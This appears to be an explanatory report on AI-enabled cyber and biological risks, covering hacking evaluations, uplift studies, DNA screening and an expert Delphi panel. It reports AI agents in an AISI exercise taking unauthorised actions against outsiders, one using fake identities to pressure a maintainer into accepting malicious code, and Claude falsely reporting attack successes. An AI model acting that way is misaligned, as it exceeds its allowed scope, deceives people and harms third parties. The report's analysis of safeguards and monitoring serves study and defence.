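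The conditions favoured the models. AISI had switched off the safeguards that limit public users, and Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching and that a setup error gave the model a head start. The missing security team may matter most, because 15 hours is long enough for an alert team to notice an intruder and respond, though a small utility with no night shift is less likely to do so.

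Tests on real software and hardware show more limits. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an evaluation by the outside testing company Irregular, the model solved 63 per cent of the easy challenges, 30 per cent of the medium ones, 39 per cent of the hard ones and none in the top category. GPT-5.6 Sol had solved between 14 and 17 per cent in the three lower categories. Astra's higher score on hard challenges than on medium ones suggests that the difficulty labels only roughly predict where a model will fail.

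Progress has also been faster than AISI expected. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports a February 2026 estimate that the length of hacking tasks models could complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, which is almost a sixfold increase a year. Two models released soon afterwards exceeded that trend.

AISI's *Incident Report* describes an exercise that the institute ran 122 times with seven models in July 2026. In 10 of the runs, agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations outside the test. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to press a maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

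Nobody had told the agents to deceive anyone. AISI had given them open internet access and turned off the developers' misuse filters, and in some runs a badly configured prompt implied that the task had no legitimate solution. But an agent also overstepped in runs without that fault. Nobody had set up live monitoring of the exercise, so AISI's general security monitoring detected the activity about three days after it began. This was a failure of integration, but it affected outsiders as a deliberate attack would have.

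Similar incidents occurred outside AISI. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all reached real systems during security tests that summer. OpenAI says that in one group of tests, Irregular had meant to keep the models off the internet, but a configuration mistake gave them access. A company that uses an AI agent to test its defences runs the same risk.

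### Attacks on record

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used its model Claude to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. Anthropic estimated that Claude had done 80 to 90 per cent of the work, with people stepping in at a few decision points. Only a few of the attacks succeeded. Claude sometimes reported successes that had not happened, so the attackers had to check its results. These figures are Anthropic's own, and the company could see Claude's activity but not everything the attackers did elsewhere.

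On 24 November 2026 the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks assisted by AI (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers used software built for testing defences, together with cheap open models or access bought from illegal resellers. In a post quoted in Whitehouse (2026), *CTO at NCSC Summary*, the agency stressed that none of the weaknesses were new, but that attackers could now exploit them more quickly, persistently and cheaply. Some attacks took services offline, and others gave intruders a foothold inside a network.

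### Restricting the models

Developers have responded by limiting who can use their models for hacking. OpenAI first released GPT-6 Astra to a small set of organisations. The public version refuses advanced offensive work, and a separate programme relaxes the limits for vetted defenders. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5 per cent of forbidden requests in tests designed to get around safeguards, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

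A single refusal rate can make the protection look stronger than it is. If attempts were independent, someone facing a 91.5 per cent refusal rate who tried ten times would get through at least once about 59 per cent of the time (1 − 0.915¹⁰). But repeated attempts are conspicuous, so refusals work best when the developer watches for accounts that keep trying. OpenAI applies stricter limits to accounts it considers risky. Illegal resellers weaken this check because the developer may see only the reseller's account.

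After publishing a model's weights, the numbers that define it, a developer cannot monitor users or withdraw access. The Chinese company Moonshot tried to limit misuse beforehand by removing cyberattack material from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro, but this did not remove the model's hacking ability.

AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that the Kimi model matched Anthropic's, which dates from June, on three new simulated networks, although neither completed the hardest one. In July, AISI had estimated that open models were four to seven months behind the leading closed models at hacking. If that gap stays the same, an open model that matches GPT-6.2 Astra at hacking could become available for anyone to download between about March and June 2027. AISI cautioned that its estimate did not show whether open models would repeat the latest jumps in capability.

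Restricted release therefore mainly gives defenders time to prepare. The Federation of American Scientists recommends delaying broad access to abilities that favour attackers while strengthening the use of AI in defence.

### Whether attackers or defenders gain more

Dave Chismon, a technology chief at the NCSC, makes the best case that AI favours attackers in its *One does not simply defend agentically*. An attack either works or fails, which gives an automated system a clear signal to learn from. Defence often has no such signal, because a quiet network may be secure or may contain an unnoticed intruder. A failed attack also does the attacker little harm, whereas a failed defensive action can break the live system it was meant to protect. As Martin reports, Chismon concludes that a person has to weigh each defensive action and answer for it, which slows defenders down.

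The best case for defenders starts with the software maker, which has the full source code and can search it for flaws before release. One repair then protects every customer who installs it. In November the NCSC's head, Richard Horne, said that major suppliers were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, and that the Linux kernel project had patched more than a thousand in a month. At that point experts had not seen a matching rise in exploitation, according to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026).

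The NCSC reported the rise in AI-assisted attacks three weeks later. Both observations can be right, because some attackers may have switched to AI for attacks they would have made anyway. Exploitation may also have been only beginning to catch up.

Chismon's argument applies mostly to acting on live networks. Searching code for flaws does give a clear signal, because engineers can test whether a reported flaw is real and whether a patch fixes it. AI should therefore help software makers a great deal, but help the organisations that run the software less, because they have to install each patch without breaking anything.

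Those organisations could become more exposed to attack even as they patch faster. Suppose attackers need 30 days to exploit a newly announced flaw and a hospital installs the patch after 20, so it is never exposed. If AI cuts the attackers' time to 2 days and the hospital's to 10, the hospital patches twice as fast but is exposed for 8 days.

Over several years, defenders could gain the advantage if software makers remove most of the old flaws. For now, attackers probably have the advantage wherever equipment is old and staff are few, as at many hospitals and water companies. These organisations can still automate some defence safely. The NCSC suggests judging each action by its reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility. Isolating one office laptop does well on all five criteria, while disconnecting a grid control centre does badly on most. Through a project called Cyber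 Shield, the agency plans to use AI agents to find and fix weaknesses across government networks and critical infrastructure. However, Chismon acknowledges that nobody has yet made autonomous defensive action safe enough to rely on.

### From costly to catastrophic

CrowdStrike's update and NotPetya were expensive, but governments could manage the consequences. A cyber event would be most likely to overwhelm a state's ability to respond if it cut off electricity across a large area for weeks. Hospitals have generators, but these need fuel deliveries. Water pumps, petrol stations, mobile phone masts and refrigerated food also depend on power, so each additional day tends to do more harm than the last.

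The Texas winter storm of February 2021 gives some idea of the harm a large power failure can cause. Millions of people lost power, many for days, and the state counted 246 deaths, most from the cold. The grid operator later said that the system had been less than five minutes from a collapse that could have lasted weeks or months. Weather caused that crisis, but an attacker could time a cyberattack on the grid to coincide with extreme cold.

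An attacker would probably have to destroy equipment to keep the power off that long. The Ukrainian utilities recovered quickly in 2015 because most of their equipment still worked. Manufacturers build large transformers to order, and a replacement can take two years or more. Attackers would also need to hit many sites at once, and industrial systems differ so much that each one used to require months of specialist study. AI agents could reduce that work, though Zero Energy tested only breaking into a company network, not destroying machinery.

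Shared suppliers could help attackers more than any gain in skill could. If an attacker has a 50 per cent chance of breaking into each of 20 utilities and the attempts are independent, the chance of breaking into all of them is about one in a million (0.5²⁰). If all 20 accept updates from the same supplier, one successful attack on that supplier might give the attacker access to all of them.

The attacker would also have to want a catastrophe. The NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) expects AI to make hostile groups faster and more efficient but not to change their goals much. Criminals want to be paid, and a state that cut off a rival's electricity would risk war. The danger is therefore greatest if a war has already begun, or if an attack spreads further than its makers intended, as NotPetya seems to have done. Smaller attacks on infrastructure are much more likely. *Cyber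 chief*, an NCSC announcement from late 2026, warns that the UK will face AI-powered attacks of this kind within two years.

An intrusion into military or nuclear networks could be catastrophic without damaging any equipment. An intruder in a nuclear command system, for example, might plant a false warning or cut the link to launch crews. Nuclear networks are harder to reach than a company's, but isolation does not fully protect them. Around 2010, Stuxnet, a program widely attributed to the United States and Israel, damaged centrifuges at an Iranian enrichment plant whose control network had no internet connection.

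An intruder who only wanted information could still cause a crisis, because spying on a network and preparing to disable it both begin with hidden access and look much the same to the defender. A government that found an intruder in its warning system during a confrontation might conclude that an attack was coming and that it had little time to launch its own weapons.

An AI agent could take the most alarming step in a cyber operation without anyone ordering it. The US National Security Agency has already experimented with using Anthropic's Mythos to look for weaknesses in foreign networks. In AISI's exercise, which had unusually loose controls, a later Mythos model took 17 of the 19 unauthorised actions. An intelligence agency would presumably supervise its agents more closely, but if an agent sent to map a rival's military network also changed something in it, the rival could not tell that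 this was a mistake.

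## Biological research and defence against outbreaks

AI agents that search software for weaknesses can also search databases of DNA. Most of what AI produces in biology is information, such as a genetic sequence or a plan for an experiment, which has no physical effect until somebody builds or tests it in a laboratory. That step gives people a chance to catch mistakes and stop misuse. But if a dangerous organism gets out, nobody can withdraw it the way CrowdStrike withdrew its faulty software update.

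### Where AI enters the work

| Use | Input | Output | Next check | Harm if the error gets through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Designing proteins or genomes | A target molecule or a stretch of DNA | New sequences | Scientists choose designs, build them and test them | A design has a dangerous property that nobody tested for |
| Planning and analysing experiments | A question, papers and data | A plan or an interpretation | A scientist reads it before starting work | Staff carry out an unsafe experiment |
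| Running an automated laboratory | A goal and the results so far | Instructions for robots | Staff approve each batch, or watch and can stop it | Robots carry out an unsafe experiment, perhaps many times |
| Screening DNA orders | The sequence and the customer's details | A decision to pass or flag the order | A specialist reviews flagged orders | A supplier ships dangerous DNA |
| Watching for outbreaks | Clinic reports, sewage samples, virus sequences | An alert | Epidemiologists investigate | A disease spreads unnoticed |

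Human review is weakest in the last two uses. A specialist sees only the orders that the software flags, so nobody reviews a dangerous order that it fails to flag. By contrast, a protein design has to work in a laboratory before anyone can use it, though that test may not show whether it is safe.

General-purpose models can now coordinate much of the work of designing proteins. A binder is a small protein that attaches tightly to a target, as many drugs do, and engineers have often needed months to design one. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders* describes a test in which two Claude models chose where to attach to each target, ran open-source design programs and screened the candidates. In one version, they could use up to 12,500 hours of computing on Nvidia's H100 chips in a 48-hour session. Some of their binders beat those of human experts. Adaptyv Bio,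 a protein-testing company, judged Claude at least as good as an expert at operating the design tools, which can be hard to install. People who couldn't run those tools themselves may therefore be able to use them through a model.

Other models write genetic code directly. Evo 2 learned from about 9 trillion letters of DNA. *How much of a reality is AI-enabled biology?* (Igiogbe, 2026) describes how researchers at the Arc Institute gave the model a long stretch of DNA as a prompt and received complete genomes for bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. They built the most promising designs and found that new viruses multiplied.

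The novelty of those viruses is disputed. In *Did AI synthesize novel viruses?*, the pseudonymous blogger eukaryote (2026) compares the method to training a model on 15,000 poems, including 134 copies of *The Rime of the Ancient Mariner*, and then asking for a poem about an albatross that starts with the original's first line. If this comparison is right, a specialist can still judge most designs by their closest natural relative, though that would become less reliable as designs moved further from anything in nature. The Federation of American Scientists wants high-risk biological design work to have independent review, logs of what the AI did, and stricter approval as the risk rises.

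AI research assistants increasingly check their own work. Claude Science, Anthropic's research software, includes an agent that checks citations and calculations before a scientist sees the results, according to R&D World. If this agent runs on the same model as the agent whose work it checks, it may miss errors it would have made itself. Real laboratory data are also messier than the examples in many tests. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced 100 routine tasks based on raw data, because charts and images chosen for scientific papers may leave out the ambiguity scientists face every day.

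In an automated laboratory, a model can propose an experiment, have robots carry it out and use the result to choose the next one. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) reports that laboratories have confirmed several findings by AI systems, but that evidence for the full loop is still often anecdotal. AI has advanced faster in mathematics, where a computer can check a candidate solution at almost no cost, than in biology, where each test is slow, expensive and only partly informative. Slow tests also give staff time to notice an unsafe plan. Staff lose some of that time when robots work through the night, so a laboratory that allows this should restrict which organisms and chemicals the robots can access.

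### The search for a new enzyme

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* announced the first result from the company's new biology laboratory. The result came from a search for reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. Enzymes found in microbes have become important laboratory tools, and CRISPR gene editing began when researchers noticed an odd repeated pattern in bacterial DNA.

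*Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026) describes how scientists gave Claude Mythos 5 a single brief, to find new reverse transcriptase systems in a database of 1.9 billion protein clusters. For each task, one agent made and carried out a plan and another checked the result. The agents could also add tasks. They worked for 21.5 hours without human input, in 949 sessions. They collected about 200,000 reverse transcriptase clusters, scored 3,564 families of possible partner proteins and sent the scientists 19 reports.

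An agent made the main discovery while following a side line of inquiry. Reading the raw DNA beside an unusual enzyme, it noted that it could see a repeated pattern "by eye". It counted the repeats, looked for anything similar in known systems and published research, and reported the find. Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues argue in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* that this is the real advance. Ordinary search programs sort sequences by features chosen beforehand, so they miss other kinds of anomaly, and human experts who might notice one cannot read billions of sequences.

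Laboratory tests showed that the repeats produce a set of distinct short RNAs. Anthropic's scientists have not yet shown that the enzyme is active, and they do not know what the system does.

Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, disputes that the discovery was new. He called it "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude, according to Hunt's *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026). Perfil's *Claude encontró una estructura genética de función desconocida en ciertos virus* (2026) reports that researchers say they had studied the same structures since 2022. Mestre did not allege deliberate copying, but thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. The company said that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations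 and that its biology team could not read them, according to *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), a New York Times article reprinted in The Irish Times.

The search is weaker evidence of what agents can do alone if people steered them towards this enzyme. Otherwise, the agents took less than a day to find something that specialists had thought worth years of study, even if they were not the first to find it. The agents did no laboratory work. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that human scientists do all of it and that the laboratory handles no pathogens that can infect people. The company mentions no outside oversight of the laboratory in its announcement.

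### How one infection can become a pandemic

A pathogen that passes between people multiplies as it spreads, so the final number of victims may have little to do with how many people the original mistake infected. By contrast, a missile that hits the wrong building does most of its damage at once, and a faulty software update reaches only the machines that install it.

Suppose that each infected person infects R others on average, and that each round of infection takes five days. Starting from one case, the number of new cases in round n is:

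New cases = Rⁿ

If R is 2, the tenth round brings 1,024 new cases on day 50, and the twentieth brings about a million on day 100. If R is 0.8, the outbreak dies out after an average of five cases in total (1 ÷ (1 − 0.8)). The number of people first infected matters much less than R. With R at 2, if an accident infects ten people instead of one, the outbreak reaches a million new cases only about 17 days sooner. Real epidemics slow down as people become immune, avoid one another or get vaccinated, so the formula describes only the early stages.

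In 2004 the SARS virus escaped from a laboratory in Beijing, and health officials stopped the outbreak after nine cases and one death. The influenza strain that spread around the world in 1977 was nearly identical to one from the 1950s, so many virologists suspect that it came from a laboratory or a vaccine trial. Neither case involved AI, but an AI system that approved an unsafe experiment could also start an outbreak without anyone intending harm.

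Even a terrible pandemic would be far from extinction. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that a first failure, its spread, the failure to stop it and the loss of any chance of recovery each need separate evidence. Growth calculations help only with spread. Because people live far apart and in very different conditions, an argument for extinction has to explain why none of them would survive.

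### Catching an outbreak early

Early warning is valuable when an outbreak grows quickly. If cases double every five days, officials who notice the outbreak ten days earlier face a quarter as many new cases. Software can look for unusual patterns in clinic reports or sewage samples long before a doctor has seen enough patients to become suspicious.

Most alerts will be false if dangerous outbreaks are rare, as with warnings of a missile attack. But epidemiologists usually have days to check an alert, and a false one may require only some laboratory tests. Outbreak surveillance can therefore tolerate many more false alarms than a nuclear warning centre can, as long as there are enough staff to investigate them. Otherwise, a real alert may wait in a queue while the disease spreads.

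The software can also fail at simple tasks such as fetching data. Laura Luebbert and her team asked several research agents, including Claude and GPT, to retrieve virus sequences from a database that virologists use for surveillance and developing diagnostic tests. Even the strongest models were not accurate enough to build a reliable dataset. Accuracy rose to nearly 100 per cent when the team gave the agents a conventional program that retrieves the data by fixed rules. Without such a program, an agent might leave out the newest sequences, and a laboratory could then design a test that misses the circulating strain.

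*Biosecurity for the Age of AI* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2026) calls for at least as much attention to AI's defensive uses as to its threats. Luebbert's result supports this, since a small piece of ordinary software removed most of the errors.

### Two kinds of uplift study

Researchers who study misuse try to measure uplift, which is how much better people do a task with AI than with the tools they already had. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of uplift in a laboratory. The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and leading language models, and 76 to use the internet alone.

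Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked on five tasks that resemble the steps of producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. They used a harmless virus. The staff gave them safety training, a stocked laboratory and a list of goals, but no instructions on how to reach the goals. The models' safety filters were off.

Four people in the AI group and five in the internet group completed the three core tasks. In the AI group, 68.8 per cent succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3 per cent in the internet group, but that gap could be due to chance. The AI group also had a higher completion rate on 21 of 22 intermediate steps. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, and a value below 1 would mean that AI made success less likely.

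The trial was too small for such difficult tasks. Its designers had expected about 19 per cent of the internet group and 40 per cent of the AI group to finish the core tasks, but so few people did that the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. It is good evidence against a very large effect from mid-2025 models, but it could easily have missed a moderate one.

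Tests on a computer gave a very different result. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), novices worked on difficult biology problems, some of which took up to 13 hours.

| | Hong and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 153 novices | 57 novices |
| Task | Five practical tasks in a laboratory | Eight sets of questions and computer problems |
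| Comparison | Internet without AI | Internet without AI, and experts on four of the sets |
| Result | 5.2 per cent finished the core tasks with AI, 6.6 per cent without | Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate, and beat the experts on three of the four sets |

The experts could not use AI and had 15 to 30 minutes for each question. The models alone often did better than the novices using them, which suggests that the novices were not using them as effectively as they could have. Most participants (89.6 per cent) reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. In an earlier comparison that Zhang and colleagues cite, the best model beat 94 per cent of expert virologists on practical troubleshooting questions.

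Studies from 2023 and 2024 mostly asked people to find information or write plans. In 2024, RAND, an American research institute, found no significant difference between attack plans that teams wrote with and without a language model. The models used in these studies are now obsolete, and the studies did not test laboratory skills.

### Why the results disagree

An exam question gives a model the relevant facts in an expert's vocabulary, whereas a novice in a laboratory has to notice that something looks wrong, describe it and recognise a bad answer. In the laboratory trial, 40 per cent of the AI group never uploaded an image to a model. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, probably because a video shows what a technique should look like. *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026) examines this gap between what biosecurity tests measure and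 the actual risk.

A laboratory project also has to succeed at every stage, whereas a test gives credit for each right answer. If a project has three stages with success rates of 80, 30 and 30 per cent, about 7 per cent of people will finish it (0.8 × 0.3 × 0.3). If AI guarantees success at the first stage but doesn't help with the others, that share rises only to 9 per cent, and a trial of 153 people would almost certainly fail to detect the difference.

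A third explanation is that the models gave bad advice. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, re-examined the trial's chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks. One task required people to choose the right materials on a computer before doing any manual work. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right materials, and only 12 of them completed the task, which made manual skill look like the main obstacle. The notebooks showed that just 29 had used materials and a method that could have worked. The success rate among people with a workable plan was therefore 41 per cent, rather than the 21 per cent given by the original count.

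The people who chose well may also have had better practical skills, so the others might have done worse than 41 per cent even with good advice. Still, the finding weakens the argument that a lack of practical skill alone held the novices back. Rodriguez and colleagues also found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and cope better with badly written questions. They expect future trials could find more uplift. The laboratory result is therefore a poor guide to current models, but their better answers do not establish how much more a novice would now achieve in the laboratory.

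### From knowledge to a weapon

To use a pathogen as a weapon, an attacker must understand how it works, obtain materials and equipment, produce the agent, keep it effective and find a way to spread it, all without anyone noticing. A language model helps most directly with knowledge and planning. It may also help a person correct mistakes at later stages, but it cannot supply a laboratory.

Sceptics argue that the real obstacles are still materials and tacit knowledge, the know-how people gain through practice. The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists in the early 1990s, but its attempts to kill people with biological agents failed. The 2025 laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues also fits this view. Participants had a working laboratory and everything else they needed, yet more than nine in ten did not finish the core tasks, even though they never had to combine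 them into one continuous project.

Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, reply that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills, so inexperience is a weak defence. The trial partly supports their argument. Experts had expected growing cells to be hard without a teacher, yet more than half of the internet group managed it. Five novices in that group completed all the core tasks without AI. A success rate of 6.6 per cent is reassuring about any one amateur, but less so if many people try. However, an attacker would also have to complete the steps that the trial left out.

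Trained scientists may be more worrying users of AI than novices. In September 2026 Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, counts five such cases. The company's wording does not show whether any of the scientists wanted a weapon, because research on dangerous pathogens can also serve medicine. Trained scientists already have practical skills and can recognise a bad answer, so trials with beginners may understate how much AI helps scientists.

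Stricter filters would also block legitimate work. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August Anthropic reduced the number of biology requests its Claude Fable 5 model blocks by about 85 per cent, because the filters were stopping too many harmless ones. It continued to block requests in sensitive areas such as virology and toxicology, so a vaccine researcher may still meet refusals that a plant biologist no longer meets. Developers also set capability thresholds for biology, which determine when a model needs stronger safeguards.

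### Screening DNA orders

Many biologists buy DNA from companies that make it to order. A careful supplier uses software to compare each sequence with those of known dangerous organisms and toxins, and checks that the customer is a genuine researcher. If the software flags an order, a specialist decides whether to fill it. This screening can catch misuse that an AI model's own safeguards missed, even if the model has already answered every question the customer asked.

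Harmless organisms share many genes with dangerous ones, so the software also flags legitimate research. AI could help by explaining what a flagged sequence probably does, or by recognising a dangerous function in an unfamiliar one. Missing a dangerous order is the more serious error, and suppliers that use the same software or database may all miss the same orders.

Many large suppliers screen voluntarily, but rules have developed slowly. A 2024 US framework was meant to make researchers buy only from suppliers that screen as a condition of federal funding, so it did not cover every buyer. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 90 days, and the deadline passed without a new version. Britain published voluntary guidance in 2024, and the European Commission proposed binding rules in December 2025. In September 2026 Gounder was still describing gaps in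 American DNA screening and in the federal rules on risky research.

Voluntary screening puts companies that screen their orders at a disadvantage, because they pay specialists to review flagged orders and sometimes keep customers waiting. A competitor that skips the checks can deliver sooner and charge less. A legal requirement would remove that advantage only if inspectors tested whether suppliers catch dangerous orders.

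## How expert panels and risk reports rate these dangers

Laboratory trials can measure how much AI helps a novice grow cells, but not how likely a pandemic or a nuclear war is, so researchers mostly ask experts to estimate that. One method is the Delphi study, in which experts give anonymous estimates, see the panel's reasons and revise their answers over several rounds. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) used it in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* to compare 24 AI risks over the five years to late 2030, with a panel of 272 experts from 37 countries.

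### The panel and its scale

The experts answered in September, October and November 2025. In the first round they gave ratings and could add reasons. In each later round they saw charts of the panel's answers and anonymous comments, with AI-written summaries, and could change their ratings. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds. Experts rated only the risks they said they knew about, so 84 people rated "weapons and cyberattacks".

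For each risk, experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm. They did this once for "business as usual", in which organisations and governments take no further measures against AI risks, and once for a future with "pragmatic" and cost-effective measures. The researchers defined each level for ten kinds of harm, including these three:

| Level | People | Money | Infrastructure |
|---|---|---|---|
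| 1. Negligible | No injuries, or minor ones | Under $10,000 | At most a brief local disruption |
| 2. Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | A city-wide power cut |
| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Several towns lose services |
| 4. Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Several cities without power |
| 5. Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths, or a threat to human existence | $100 billion to more than $10 trillion | Several countries without power |

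The other kinds include damage to privacy, democracy and the environment, so a permanent worldwide dictatorship also counts as catastrophic. If an event would do several kinds of harm, experts had to use the highest level that applied, according to MIT FutureTech, the research group behind the study.

The severity score is an average of the levels, weighted by the points. As an invented example, an expert who gave the five levels 5, 15, 30, 30 and 20 points would produce this score:

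Severity = (0.05 × 1) + (0.15 × 2) + (0.30 × 3) + (0.30 × 4) + (0.20 × 5) = 3.45

Weapons and cyberattacks averaged 3.49 out of 5 under business as usual. Dangerous capabilities and competitive dynamics (a race between developers or states) had the same score. On average, experts put 21.0 per cent of their points for weapons and cyberattacks on the catastrophic level.

MIT's *AI Priority Risk View*, an interactive chart of the results, misleadingly labels that figure as the percentage of experts "who chose Catastrophic". The experts divided points among the levels, and the figure is an average, which also hides disagreement. If four experts in five had given a catastrophe 5 points and the fifth had given it 85, the average would be 21, even though most of them thought a catastrophe unlikely. Saeri and colleagues report that their experts disagreed sharply about how likely catastrophic outcomes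 were.

The figure has a 95 per cent interval of 15.1 to 27.5 per cent, which the researchers calculated by drawing many random samples from the experts' answers and averaging each one. The interval indicates how much the result might change with a different panel of similar people, but not how far such people, as a group, might be from the truth.

The severity score also treats every step on the scale as equal. Level 4 begins at about 100 deaths and level 5 at a million, so the strike on the school in Minab would get the same level as a war that killed 900,000 people. Calculating expected deaths would distinguish the two.

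### What the weapons figure covers

The weapons category covers deliberate acts, including using AI to write malware, to develop or improve weapons (including autonomous, chemical, biological and nuclear ones), and to cause mass harm with weapons. It includes a pathogen that terrorists design with a model's help, but not a nuclear launch after a software system's false warning, because nobody set out to do harm with AI. In the study, the software's mistake falls under "lack of capability or robustness", and an officer's misplaced trust in it falls under "overreliance and unsafe use".

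The "dangerous capabilities" category covers harm from what an AI system can do, such as designing weapons or deceiving people, whether the cause is misuse, an accident or a system pursuing its own goals. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that it overlaps with weapons and cyberattacks.

The table matches some of the categories with examples. The panel rated whole categories and did not see these examples.

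| Example | Category | Experts | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | With pragmatic measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terrorists use a model to design a pathogen | Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 21.0% | 12% |
| A system able to design weapons causes mass harm by accident | Dangerous capabilities | 120 | 21.5% | 12% |
| A coup leader controls an army of obedient machines | Power centralisation | 80 | 18.0% | 11% |
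| An agent works against its operator | Misalignment | 125 | About 17% | 9% |
| States field untested weapons to keep up with rivals | Competitive dynamics | 68 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Warning software mistakes sunlit cloud for missiles | Lack of capability or robustness | 127 | At least 5% | At least 5% |
| An officer believes the false alarm | Overreliance and unsafe use | 111 | At least 5% | At least 5% |
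| Two armies' drones keep answering each other's fire | Multi-agent risks | 109 | At least 5% | At least 5% |

The 5 per cent in the last three rows is the minimum for all 24 risks, even with pragmatic measures. Overreliance ranked 20th of the 24 by severity.

That low rank is weak evidence of how dangerous overreliance is in warning centres. The experts had to give a single rating to all overreliance, including emotional dependence on a chatbot and trusting one in a medical emergency. An expert could believe that overreliance might start a nuclear war and still put most of the points on milder harm, because most overreliance has nothing to do with nuclear weapons. The rating for system failure has the same problem, because that category includes every kind of unreliable AI.

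Overreliance ranked higher, at eighth, when the whole panel was asked to pick the three risks that concerned them most. Saeri and colleagues suggest that experts may have been weighing concerns that the severity scale misses, or reacting to well-known risks outside their own fields. The weapons and cyberattacks category came first, chosen by 26.8 per cent of the panel. Random picks would have given each risk 12.5 per cent.

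The panel also rated national security as one of the three most vulnerable sectors, along with information and finance. The sector's ratings were highest for dangerous capabilities and for weapons and cyberattacks. One expert called it both a target for attacks and a field where AI failures "could trigger cascading geopolitical consequences". The study defines the sector as the armed forces, and vulnerability as how exposed something is and how badly it would suffer. The rating therefore covers harm to the armed forces better than harm that their failures could do to others.

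### What may have raised the estimates

Panel members needed two years in a relevant job, such as AI governance or safety, or three substantial contributions to research on AI risk. Someone who thinks the risks are trivial is unlikely to spend years on them. The researchers tracked 826 invitations, and 163 led to a completed survey. The rest of the panel came through a public sign-up form and professional networks, which may have attracted people who were already worried. Experts also rated their own specialities, where their concern may be greatest.

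Saeri and colleagues acknowledge these problems but argue that generalist forecasters lack the knowledge to tell 24 technical risks apart. That is a reasonable defence of asking specialists, but few of those surveyed worked in the institutions concerned. Of the 227 who gave their type of employer, 12 worked for governments and 9 for leading AI companies.

The wording of the scale can also anchor people's estimates. In the first draft, a loss of $10 billion counted as catastrophic. Test participants objected that some risks already cost more than that every year, so the researchers raised the figure to $100 billion. Under the first version, an expert who took the scale literally would have had to rate a catastrophe from cybercrime as almost certain. After the change, a loss of $50 billion fits no level. Saeri and colleagues warn that small changes in the definitions could move a risk across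 the 10 per cent threshold. Their most quoted finding, that 18 of the 24 risks have at least a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe, depends on that threshold.

Asking experts to divide points among five levels may also have raised the estimates, since people tend to give every option something. An expert with no idea what to expect might give each level 20 points, close to the panel's 21.0 for weapons and cyberattacks. The experts did distinguish between risks, so this habit cannot explain the whole result, but it may help explain why they gave even exposure to toxic content at least a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe.

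The definition of catastrophe also covers much more than mass death. NotPetya did about $10 billion of damage, and an attack ten times as expensive would qualify even if it killed no one. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) presented the result as a 20 per cent chance that AI would acquire dangerous weapons abilities or do harm on a scale that "could kill millions". The published average does not show how many of those percentage points came from experts who were thinking about deaths.

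The experts may have had different measures in mind when they gave the lower figure of 12 per cent, such as stricter screening of DNA orders or a treaty. The researchers deliberately kept their description of pragmatic measures short so that experts would not fix on a particular budget. The drop from 21 to 12 per cent therefore suggests that the panel thought something useful could be done, but it does not estimate the effect of any actual policy.

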